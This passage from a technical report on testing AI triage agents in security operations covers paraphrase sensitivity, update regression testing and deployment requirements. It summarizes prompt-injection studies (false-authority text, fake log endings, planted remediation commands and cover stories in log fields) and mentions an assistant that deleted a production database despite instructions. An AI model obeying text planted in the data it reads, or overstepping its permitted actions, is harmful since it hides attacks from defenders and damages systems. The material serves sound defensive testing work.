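| Paraphrase 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Both agents escalate 70% of the time. If the wording made no difference, each count out of ten would typically fall within about 1.4 of seven, since √(10 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 1.4. All of Agent B's counts do. Chance alone would produce counts as uneven as Agent A's less than 1% of the time, so the wording almost certainly affects whether Agent A escalates.

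The team can also put a number on it. For a verdict that is "escalate" with overall probability p, the total variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for both agents. It splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = (variance of the rates pⱼ between wordings) + (average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) within wordings)

Agent A's variance is 0.068 between wordings and 0.142 within them. Agent B's is 0.004 between wordings and 0.206 within them. With ten runs per wording, chance alone would produce a between-wording variance of about 0.017, so only the excess over that is evidence that the wording affects the agent's behavior.

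The two agents need different fixes. Agent B is erratic under every wording, so rewriting its instructions in similar ways won't help. Agent A does fairly well with its original instructions, but an engineer who later edits them could write something like paraphrase 3. The team should find out what in that paraphrase caused the trouble.

A team that runs each wording only once, a common shortcut, can't tell these agents apart. Agent B would give at least one dissenting verdict among five wordings about 83% of the time, and the team would wrongly blame the wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models' results to changes in the prompt, but they treat this figure as an upper limit because they ran each version only once.

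### The Princeton robustness tests

Rabanser and colleagues subjected their 15 models, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026, to three kinds of disturbance. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In a separate test, software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%. In another, it altered the tools' interfaces by renaming fields, changing date and time formats and wrapping responses in an extra layer. For each disturbance, the score is

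R = min(accuracy with the disturbance / accuracy without it, 1)

Most models scored close to 1 with faults and altered interfaces. Scores for paraphrases varied widely, and the latest models did modestly better. When tasks were paraphrased, most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on the web-research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools leave few ways to act on a misreading, whereas a model that misreads a research question can run an entirely different search. The work of an agent that writes its own log searches is probably closer to the web-research tasks.

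Models handle broken tools better than rephrased requests, but the comparison is uneven because the agent rarely sees a tool error. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes an error to the agent. With an initial failure rate of 20%, the agent sees an error on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). A SIEM that goes down for an hour during an attack would be a much harder test.

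The paraphrases also change more than the wording. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and one of its paraphrases is simply about Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. Typos may matter more than rephrasing. On multiple-choice questions, Romanou and colleagues found that the most damaging typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most damaging clean paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7 points. A SOC should test typos separately because they are likely when analysts type requests to an agent, but much less likely in standing instructions that engineers review.

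Agents may be especially sensitive to wording when their instructions are open-ended. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports a small pilot with agents that had no assigned goal. Under the original prompt, one Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of its runs. Under two rewordings with the same meaning, it did so in 0% and 100% of runs. The pilot had only 80 runs in total, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but swings that large are a reason to tell a triage agent what to check instead of asking it to use its judgment.

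### Verdicts that flip in both directions

The Princeton score compares two averages, so it can hide changed verdicts, as an average across reruns can. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 alerts right. After a rewording, it gets ten of those wrong but corrects ten of its earlier mistakes. Its accuracy is still 80%, so R = 1, even though 20 verdicts changed. If it had corrected 15 mistakes, the ratio would be 85/80, but R would still be 1 because it is capped there. The ten new errors could all be missed attacks and the ten corrections all harmless logins, which a SOC manager would consider a worse result.

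*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compares each answer with the same agent's answer to the original question, whether or not that answer was right. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or irrelevant additions did. Answers can also change when the same question is rerun, but this affects both groups, so taking the difference should remove much of it. However, the models tested were mostly small or old, and the tasks were mathematics and factual questions. Small models also wrote and checked the rewordings (three and seven billion parameters, respectively), so some rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question.

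The most useful report for a SOC gives the number of verdicts that changed from "escalate" to "close" and the number that changed the other way, next to the same two counts for reruns of the original wording. It should also list any containment action whose target changed.

### When the evidence changes format

Renamed fields are riskier in a SOC than the near-perfect Princeton scores suggest. In the airline tests, the agents received tool definitions with the new names, and the software translated those names back before running each call. An agent that writes SIEM searches may not have this translation. If an update renames the source address field and the agent still searches for the old name, the search may return nothing. The agent may then dismiss the alert, as most of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested did.

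The team should therefore rename a field in the stored logs without telling the agent. A good agent will look up the available fields or escalate because it can't find the evidence. Tool names need a separate test. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a method that replaces each tool's name with a synonym in everything the agent reads, then translates the agent's calls back to the original names. Several reviewers confirm that the new names make the task neither easier nor harder.

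Reformatting can also change the facts by accident. "04/05/2026" is April 5 to an American reader and May 4 to a British one, and if a timestamp loses its time zone, the agent can't tell exactly when the login happened. If it escalates because it doesn't know which hour to search, it has behaved well and the test case is faulty.

### Orders planted in the logs

Attackers have already started to write text aimed at AI systems. Nakajima (2026) presented a malware sample at the Black Hat Asia conference that contained a request for AI systems to report finding no malware. The security company LevelBlue describes how text in Windows event logs could steer a Microsoft agent that summarizes them. Microsoft decided that the problem did not need an immediate fix.

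In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), Pandey and Bhujang measured how text planted in logs affects three SOC tasks: classifying logs as benign or malicious, summarizing them, and recommending a response. Each test condition had 200 synthetic logs, of which 120 recorded attacks. The researchers planted text in one attacker-controlled field of each of those 120 logs and counted how often it suppressed or played down the attack. The text was either a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim to be a senior member of the security team, an imitation of the end of the log followed by an official verdict, or an order disguised as encoded data. They tested each of these four kinds on every task at four levels of defense, for 48 conditions in total.

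Plain orders and disguised ones never changed a classification, but false authority and fake endings often worked.

| Defense | False authority, classification | Fake ending, summaries | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Labels that mark log fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Labels and a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

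The defense with the best average is not the best against either of these attacks. An intruder will use whichever text works, so the worst result is more informative than the average, which includes two kinds of text that almost always failed. Those failures still serve as a rough control. The model classified none of those attack logs as benign, so the planted text almost certainly caused the 68%.

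A test has to check the summaries as well as the final label. With no defense, the fake ending never produced an explicit "benign" label, but 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. An analyst who read only one of these summaries would have little reason to open the log.

This study tested only GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, and gave it no tools. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that could propose commands to fix cloud systems. Shah planted commands in 32 realistic logs and error reports, added ten harmless ones as controls, and ran each five times per model. When the instructions allowed fixes, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Adding an instruction to report findings without executing fixes brought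 every model below 2% except Llama, which still issued the planted command in 30% of runs.

The control runs, which used harmless logs, change the interpretation of some of these results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued some other risky command in 19.4% of the attack runs and in none of the control runs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 issued risky commands in 15.6% of attack runs and 18% of control runs, so its problem is a general readiness to change things. Without the control runs, the attack would have appeared to cause this behavior.

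Newer models are still vulnerable to planted instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a general benchmark, found that these instructions compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5-Nano, at 26.3% against 8.4%, while the later GPT-5.4 was at 12.6%. Security tasks were no safer than others.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 on alerts from a simulated cloud provider. Language-model triage removed 90% of the false alarms that reached it but also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks. It missed more when attackers wrote false but innocent explanations into fields they controlled, such as a mention of a business trip in the browser name.

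A cover story, such as a false travel claim, is harder to screen out than an order because it doesn't tell the agent to do anything. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to screen log text before the agent read it. Detection of planted text rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, but median processing time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The screen separates logs that describe an event from logs that contain orders. A false travel claim looks like a description, so it could well pass. The agent has to check the claim against the travel calendar to catch it.

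An intruder can also try a different text with every login attempt. Xu and colleagues therefore count a case as a success only if the model decides correctly under all 32 attack texts in a fixed set. Their model succeeded on 95.77% of cases and the best competing model on 80.98%. A SOC should score its agent the same way, because one successful planted text is enough to close the finance alert.

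## How is behavior checked when the model is updated?

Rerun and rewording tests cover one version of an agent, and few SOCs will run that version for long. Model developers retire old models, engineers edit instructions, and vendors change their tools. After each change, the operator needs to know which alerts the agent now handles differently and whether any of the differences could do harm, neither of which can be learned from a new accuracy score.

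### What can change under an agent

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of programming prompts, found that output format changed across several Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. If a playbook reads the agent's verdict from a particular field, a wrapper like that can break the playbook even when the verdict is right.

The serving software can also change while the model stays the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions under different conditions in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. In a plain rerun, 1.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Using different hardware, a different serving program or a different number of GPUs changed 2.4% to 2.8%. A compressed copy of the model, which stores its numbers with fewer digits,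 changed 8.7%, although its average accuracy was almost the same as the original's.

Engineers also edit the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), an edit removed a reminder about a strict policy. The measured rate of policy violations rose from 0 to 0.12, and the developers reversed the edit.

A tool update may rename a log field or give the agent a new action. A new detection rule changes the alerts the agent receives without changing the agent itself, so an agent that the team tested on suspicious logins may have to investigate cloud storage.

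Some agents look up how analysts resolved similar alerts in a stored case history. That history grows every day, so an agent's behavior can change even when nobody has released an update. If an analyst wrongly closes one foreign login as business travel, the agent may find that case a week later and close the finance alert. Replacing the search component can also change the agent's behavior. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how many individual queries get worse when a developer replaces only the component that retrieves documents.

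Pan and colleagues argue that a team should document every such change and retest the affected parts, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent at Oracle that records its own version, the model and the prompt version at the start of each investigation. A SOC should also record the versions of its tools and detection rules, and save dated copies of the case history. Changing one thing at a time helps too, because otherwise the team can't tell which change caused a new mistake.

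### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Pinning a model means requesting a specific version by its full identifier, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Pinning lets the team decide when to switch, but only until the provider retires that version. After that, requests fail and the agent stops working.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page and OpenAI's equivalent state how much notice customers get before a model is retired. SOCs also get models through hosting companies such as DigitalOcean, which have their own terms.

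| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialized variants | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: notice on October 1, 2026, shutdown on April 1, 2027 |
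| OpenAI, preview | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview: notice on November 5, 2026, shutdown on February 1, 2027 |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | It may follow the original provider's schedule for commercial models |

These minimums have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten them for safety or compliance reasons, and its schedule gives the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions only three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. For the cyber preview, the recommended replacement is "the most capable cyber model available to you", so a security team must first find out which model that is. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages set their own dates instead of following Anthropic's.

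Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. A SOC that relied on temperature zero would have to retest its agent without that setting.

A SOC that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep using the same model indefinitely, but it has to maintain the serving software itself and retest the agent whenever that software changes.

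### Does a pinned model stay the same?

A model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 everyday tests, such as decoding ciphers and reading transit maps, on models from seven providers. They tested most models daily from August 17 to 31, 2026, and the rest less often. Scores fluctuated enough to change the rankings. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on August 17 but lost to it on August 23 and 26. No model's scores rose or fell steadily.

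Chance could explain this result, so it is weak evidence that providers keep altering their models. The two models averaged 73% and 72%, and a single test is worth about one percentage point, so a couple of changed answers could reverse their order. Each model also ran at most once a day, so there is no way to separate real changes from ordinary variation between reruns. *Test Before You Deploy* has the same problem. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the paper cites as a sign of silent infrastructure changes, but random sampling could also have caused the failure.

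There is better evidence for one change. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 75% on July 26, and its score dropped the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the alteration may explain the drop. This is possible, but scores also tend to fall by chance after an all-time high. Whatever caused the drop, the announcement shows that a provider may change a model and keep its name.

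A SOC can check for drift by running perhaps 50 stored alerts through the agent five times every morning. If results differ more between days than between runs on the same day, something has probably changed, and the team should run its full update test.

### The update test

The full test has six steps:

1. Freeze a replay set, which is a fixed collection of past or simulated alerts, stored with the evidence that the agent's tools returned.
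2. Run the old and new versions on the whole set several times each.
3. List every alert on which the agent's action, or the target of that action, has changed.
4. Review the negative flips, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong, starting with the most harmful.
5. Run the new version beside the old one on live alerts without letting it act.
6. Release the new version in stages, with a way back.

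*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of tests that covers the core work and previously observed failures. For a SOC, that means common alerts, past mistakes and simulated attacks. The tests should run automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval system changes.

Vispute and Kadam call this kind of test "mock replay". The new version investigates an old case, but its tool calls return recorded results. The team should also rerun the old version, because its saved verdicts from last spring were produced with the serving software used at the time.

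Recordings can also test the ordinary code around a model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays a model's recorded decisions while running new tool code live. In one of its six incidents, an agent misread a request to sell about $1,000 of stock as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test failed with the original tool and passed once the tool had a limit. A SOC could likewise replay a mistaken decision to isolate the finance server and check that a new action gate blocks it. Such a replay doesn't show what a new model would propose, and each recording covers only one situation. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the tools' safety code, and no test built from their recordings could have detected 110 of them.

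### A thousand alerts, before and after

Suppose a team replays each of 1,000 alerts several times and counts a verdict as right if most of the runs are right. After the model update, accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 925 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 15 |

The net gain of 10 alerts comes from 60 changes, with 35 alerts going from wrong to correct and 25 from correct to wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct cases that become wrong. Here it is 25/950, or 2.6%.

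McNemar's test shows whether the gain is likely to hold on other alerts. It ignores the 940 alerts on which the versions were both right or both wrong, because they carry no information about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 60 would be as likely to improve as to get worse, like a coin toss. With b alerts newly wrong and c newly right, and with the continuity correction used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the statistic is

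χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|25 − 35| − 1)² / 60 = 1.35

This gives a p-value of about 0.25. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. With the same proportions, the team would need about 2,500 alerts to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided form of the test, which checks only whether the new version is worse. Here it gives p of about 0.92, so it would not flag the update. That result is reasonable for average accuracy, but 25 alerts still went wrong. Some of these errors may be due to chance, so the team should rerun those alerts many times on each version. Any that stay wrong are known failures of the new version, whereas the one-percentage-point gain is only an estimate.

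Negative flips are common even when an update is a clear improvement. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of small open-weight models, all of which raised average accuracy. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and five of the updates each broke 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities, but none worked for every task and update. Results might be better with newer models, but for now a SOC should plan to read the changed cases.

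A SOC can run fewer tests by dropping cases whose results rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran one benchmark ten times and removed the questions whose results never varied. This cut the benchmark by almost half and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed models caused. The missing 11% to 14% could include the worst mistakes, so a SOC should keep every alert that involves containment in its tests, however stable the results have been.

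### When one flip outweighs the gain

Suppose all 35 newly correct alerts are harmless logins that the old version escalated and the new version closes. Each saves an analyst a ten-minute review. Of the 25 newly wrong alerts, 24 are harmless logins that the new version escalates, and each adds a ten-minute review. The net saving so far is 11 reviews, or just under two hours.

The remaining alert comes from a routine vulnerability scan of the finance server. The old version closed the alert, but the new version isolates the server, which halts payments. Few companies would accept that to save an analyst two hours.

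The mistake may also recur. If the SOC handles 500 alerts a day and the replay set resembles its normal queue, one such mistake per 1,000 alerts means one every two days. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single case, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly three a day to one every 11 weeks.

A team that rejected every update with a serious negative flip might never update at all. The old version has known mistakes too, and if one of the 35 improvements were catching an attack that the old version missed, keeping the old version could be more dangerous. The team could also use the new version with limits, letting it triage alerts but not isolate servers until engineers have fixed the problem.

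### What replay misses

A new version of an agent may ask for evidence that the recording doesn't contain, such as the accountant's file downloads if the old version never searched for them. Chawla and Koul's software stops with an error if a replayed step happens more or fewer times than in the recording, which is much safer than returning an empty result. The team should count these cases as unresolved rather than failed, since otherwise they would penalize the new version for investigating more thoroughly.

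Storing all the logs from the relevant hours, not just the results of the old agent's searches, solves much of this problem because the new version can run its own searches on them. This takes more storage, and the team has to remove any passwords and personal data from the logs. Another option is to simulate an attack in a test network, where the agent can investigate freely. The live systems can't be used instead because they will have changed since the alert.

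An agent that replays a June alert in December and asks for "the last 24 hours" will search December logs instead of June ones unless the replay software sets the clock back.

Test alerts also become outdated. The company may have replaced its remote-access service since the team built the test set, and attackers may have changed their methods. A newer model may also have learned about a well-known attack from public reports, which would make the old alert easier than a new one. The team can add recent alerts every month while keeping a fixed core for comparing model versions.

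The last problem is that engineers can overfit the prompt to the test alerts. If they keep rewriting it until all 25 negative flips disappear, the agent may have improved only on those 25 alerts. The team should keep a second set of alerts that the engineers never see and use it only for the final check before release.

### Running in parallel, then releasing in stages

In a parallel run, both versions receive each live alert at the same time, but only the old version can act on it. The new version can search the logs, but the software records any containment action it proposes without carrying it out. Analysts shouldn't see the new version's verdict before they reach their own, because it might influence them.

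The team will review the alerts on which the two versions disagree, but it should also check a random sample of those that both versions closed, since both may miss the same attacks. A two-week run at 500 alerts a day covers 7,000 alerts but may include no serious attack, so the team should stage a few. A parallel run also can't show how the new version responds to the effects of its own actions, because that version takes none during the run.

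Staged release limits the damage from problems the earlier steps missed. The new version might begin by closing low-risk alerts for a few office laptops, then handle more machines, and only later isolate servers. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports on more than 20 internal releases of a language-model application over four weeks. No version that passed the automated checks later had to be rolled back. This is encouraging, but the study did not compare these releases with ones that skipped the checks, and four weeks is a short time for hidden mistakes to appear.

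To roll back an update, the team needs the whole old configuration, including the prompt, the tools and the case history. Rolling back doesn't reopen alerts that the new version wrongly closed, so the team has to investigate those again. The team can't roll back once the provider retires the old model. With 60 days' notice, a team that spends two weeks each on replay, the parallel run and staged release has only 18 days left to roll back.

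### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). The update did not involve a language model. It contained pattern-matching rules for Falcon, a program that detects and blocks attacks on customers' machines. The incident still shows what can happen when a security vendor releases an update to all its customers at once.

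CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule, added in February 2024, that had 21 fields when the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every automated test used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed to read the missing value.

One of the July rules had a specific pattern in that field. CrowdStrike's validation software approved the rule because it also assumed there would be 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

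CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that the company had relied on its March tests, its validator and several earlier successful releases. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked. The company also had no staged rollout for this kind of update. iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* adds that customers could not control when they received it. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the faulty update.

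CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with something other than a wildcard, and tests each new rule individually. New rules go first to a small "canary" group and then to progressively larger groups. CrowdStrike waits after each step and rolls the update back if problems appear. Customers can also choose where and when to install these updates. A SOC that buys its agent from a vendor needs the same choice, because otherwise the vendor can replace the version the SOC tested.

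## How can predictability be written into a deployment requirement?

A deployment requirement is a written list of conditions that an agent must meet before it may take a particular action, and must keep meeting afterwards. Unless a SOC decides beforehand what results are good enough, it can run every test described so far and still not know whether to release its agent. "The agent must be predictable" is too vague a requirement, because two people could look at the same 1,000 reruns and disagree about whether the agent passed.

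Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the agent's operating conditions, and evidence. "The agent is reliable at triage" has none of these. A testable version would be "On login alerts from the finance server, with the SIEM and the travel calendar available, the agent wrongly closes fewer than 1% of stolen-password alerts, and it closed none of 300 such alerts in testing."

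Pan and colleagues also suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, including which tools and machines it may use, what it must never do and when it must ask for help. But they would give it only the permissions of an untrusted account and have separate software enforce the limits.

### Five actions and how far they can be undone

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but reversibility is easy to misjudge in a SOC.

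Reading a log changes nothing, although it may expose personal data. Anyone can reopen a wrongly closed alert, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Isolating a laptop stops one person from working until an analyst reconnects it. Disabling an administrator's account can lock out the person who would have undone the mistake. Isolating a production server is the most disruptive of the five actions. An engineer can reconnect the finance server in minutes, but reconnecting it won't undo a missed payroll.

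| Action | What must never vary | What may vary | When the agent must escalate | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | The agent cannot alter logs or open restricted ones | Search terms and their order | A log it needs is missing | Every attempt to alter a log or open a restricted one fails |
| Close an alert | The agent makes every required check and never treats an empty search as proof of innocence | Other searches, wording of the report | A required check fails, or the evidence conflicts | No wrong closures on several hundred different attack alerts |
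| Isolate a laptop | The agent isolates only the machine that the evidence identifies | Order of searches, wording of the reason | The laptop is on the excluded list or missing from the inventory | The full requirement below |
| Disable an administrator's account | A human approves first, and a second administrator account works | The supporting evidence that the agent collects | Always | Software blocks every unapproved request, and staff have rehearsed using the second account |
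| Isolate a production server | Someone who knows what the server does approves first | The supporting evidence that the agent collects | Always | Software blocks every unapproved request, and staff have rehearsed reconnecting the server |

The same command can belong in different rows. Isolating one laptop is a nuisance, but isolating 400 at once could close the company for the day. The requirement therefore has to cover the type, target and number of actions.

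### Outcomes, steps and prohibitions

A requirement can specify the outcomes the agent must produce, the steps it must take or the actions it must never take. Most SOCs will need all three kinds of requirement, because each kind fails in a different way.

An outcome requirement limits how often the agent reaches the wrong result, for example by wrongly closing an alert. It lets the agent investigate however suits the case. But the team needs many alerts with known answers to test whether the agent meets the requirement, and a 1% limit does not guarantee the right result for any particular alert.

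A requirement on the agent's steps is easier to check than one on outcomes. A reviewer can see in the tool records whether the agent looked at the user's travel calendar, without having to know whether the login was malicious. The requirement should list the checks the agent must make before it closes an alert or isolates a machine, but allow them in any order. The team also has to test outcomes, because an agent can open the calendar and ignore what it finds.

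A prohibition, such as "never isolate a domain controller", applies to every run. Domain controllers are the servers that check everyone's passwords, so isolating all of them would stop most of the company from logging in. Software can check the target against a list of domain controllers before the command runs. But a prohibition covers only what someone anticipated, and it fails if the inventory lists a domain controller as an office computer. Telling the agent about the prohibition isn't enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

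### Why a good average can't make up for a prohibited action

Suppose a SOC awards one point for each correct result on 1,000 test alerts and deploys any agent that scores at least 950. An agent that scores 985 would pass even if it isolated the domain controllers in one of its 15 failures.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average hides the difference between an agent that is always slightly unsafe and one that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so better performance elsewhere cannot offset any deterioration in it.

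Their separate safety score is

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This is still an average. An agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent that commits the worst kind of violation on 1% of tasks. A SOC should therefore list every serious violation individually. Rabanser and colleagues also use a language model to judge whether a violation occurred. For containment, ordinary software can compare the target of each command with the list of excluded machines, which leaves much less room for error.

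The team needs software that blocks prohibited actions, because no realistic number of clean tests would be reassuring enough. A large enough penalty in the scoring system would have the same effect as a prohibition, but no one knows how large to make it. The team would also need to know how often the prohibited action happens, and testing can't establish that for rare events. If 1,000 test alerts produce no prohibited action, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule. At 500 alerts a day, that could mean three prohibited actions every two days.

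Prohibitions can also delay containment. If an intruder controls a domain controller that the agent is forbidden to isolate, the machine stays connected until a person approves an exception. The list of such machines should be short, and for each one the SOC should name someone who can approve an exception at any hour.

The team should also count attempts separately from completed actions. If the software stops the agent from isolating a domain controller, no harm follows, but the agent still chose the wrong action, and the software block is the only safeguard left. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend prioritizing reviews of cases where a guardrail triggered or a human refused an action.

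### A worked requirement for isolating a machine

This example is for a company with several thousand office laptops and about 20 harmless laptop alerts a day. **All its numbers are illustrative.**

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may isolate a company-owned office laptop without approval. For any other machine, it may only recommend isolation. |
| Preconditions | The inventory lists the machine as an office laptop. Two records from different sensors, both less than 15 minutes old, link it to malicious activity. The agent has isolated fewer than three laptops in the past hour. |
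| Excluded machines | All servers, including domain controllers; medical and industrial equipment; the SOC's own computers; laptops of on-call staff; anything missing from the inventory. |
| Maximum error rate | With 95% confidence, the agent wrongly isolates a laptop on fewer than 1% of harmless alerts, and neither isolates nor escalates on fewer than 5% of attacks. It never isolates an excluded machine. |
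| Test cases | 300 different harmless alerts and 60 different simulated attacks, with no failures. |
| Reruns | Five runs of every case, spread over at least three days. One bad run makes the whole case a failure. |
| Paraphrases | For 30 of the harmless alerts and 30 of the attacks, five more runs under each of four rewordings of the instructions, also with no failures. |
| Time limit | The agent isolates or escalates within five minutes of the alert. Otherwise, software pages the on-call analyst. |
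| Rollback | An analyst reviews each isolation within 30 minutes and can reconnect the laptop remotely within ten more. The team rehearses this every month. |
| Withdrawal of permission | The agent isolates an excluded machine, cites a record that doesn't exist, or wrongly isolates five laptops in seven days. Logging fails. Someone changes the model, instructions or tools without a retest. |

Ordinary software, not the agent, checks the preconditions. The software can confirm that two records exist and name the right laptop, but not that they prove an attack, so the requirement also needs an error rate.

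The numbers of test cases come from the 3/n rule, since 3/300 is 1% and 3/60 is 5%. The reruns don't count towards n. The tests take 3,000 runs in total, 1,800 with the normal instructions and 1,200 with the rewordings.

A test that allows no failures will reject many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit, but its chance of getting through 300 harmless alerts without a failure is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. Allowing one failure in a test of about 470 alerts gives the same assurance and raises that agent's chance of passing to 32%. Larger tests that allow more failures would raise it further.

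The team also shouldn't keep rerunning the test until the agent passes. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, even with fresh alerts. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. After a failed test, the engineers should find and fix the cause before testing again on new cases, and they should keep a record of every attempt.

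The weekly limit on wrong isolations needs a similar calculation. With 20 harmless alerts a day and a 1% error rate, the agent would wrongly isolate an average of 1.4 laptops a week. If the team withdrew permission after two wrong isolations, it would suspend the agent in about 41% of weeks even though the agent met the requirement. With a limit of five, that would fall to 1.4% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 5%, the agent would have about an 83% chance of reaching the limit of five within a week.

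When the agent loses permission, it can still investigate and recommend, but an analyst has to approve every isolation. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses as the risk increases, from extra logging through pausing and human confirmation to blocking the action or isolating the system. A named manager should decide whether to restore permission, based on a new test result, because an engineer who wants the queue cleared may restore it too soon.

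The rollback clause does not make isolations expire automatically. Reconnecting every laptop after an hour would limit the damage from wrong isolations, but it would also let a real intruder back onto the network if the analyst slept through the page.

### How costs change the numbers

The 1% limit comes from a rough budget. Suppose a wrongly isolated laptop costs $250 in lost work, and the company will accept an average loss of $50 a day. With N harmless alerts a day, a cost of W per wrong isolation and a daily budget of B, the highest acceptable error rate is

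r = B / (N × W) = 50 / (20 × 250) = 1%

Now suppose the finance server produces two harmless alerts a day and a wrong isolation costs $100,000. The same budget gives a limit of 50 / (2 × 100,000), or 0.025%. By the 3/n rule, the team would need to test the agent on 12,000 different harmless alerts without a failure, and the server would take more than 16 years to produce that many. The company could accept a larger loss, but it can't realistically show by testing that the agent meets this limit, which is a good reason to require human approval for production servers.

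Waiting for approval also has a cost. Let p be the probability that the machine is under attack, W the cost of isolating it wrongly and D the extra damage if an attacker stays connected while a human decides. Isolating at once is better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when

p > W / (W + D)

| Situation | W | D | Isolate at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, analyst answers in 30 minutes | $250 | $3,000 | 8% |
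| Laptop, analyst answers in 2 minutes | $250 | $200 | 56% |
| Finance server, slow data theft, 30-minute wait | $100,000 | $30,000 | 77% |
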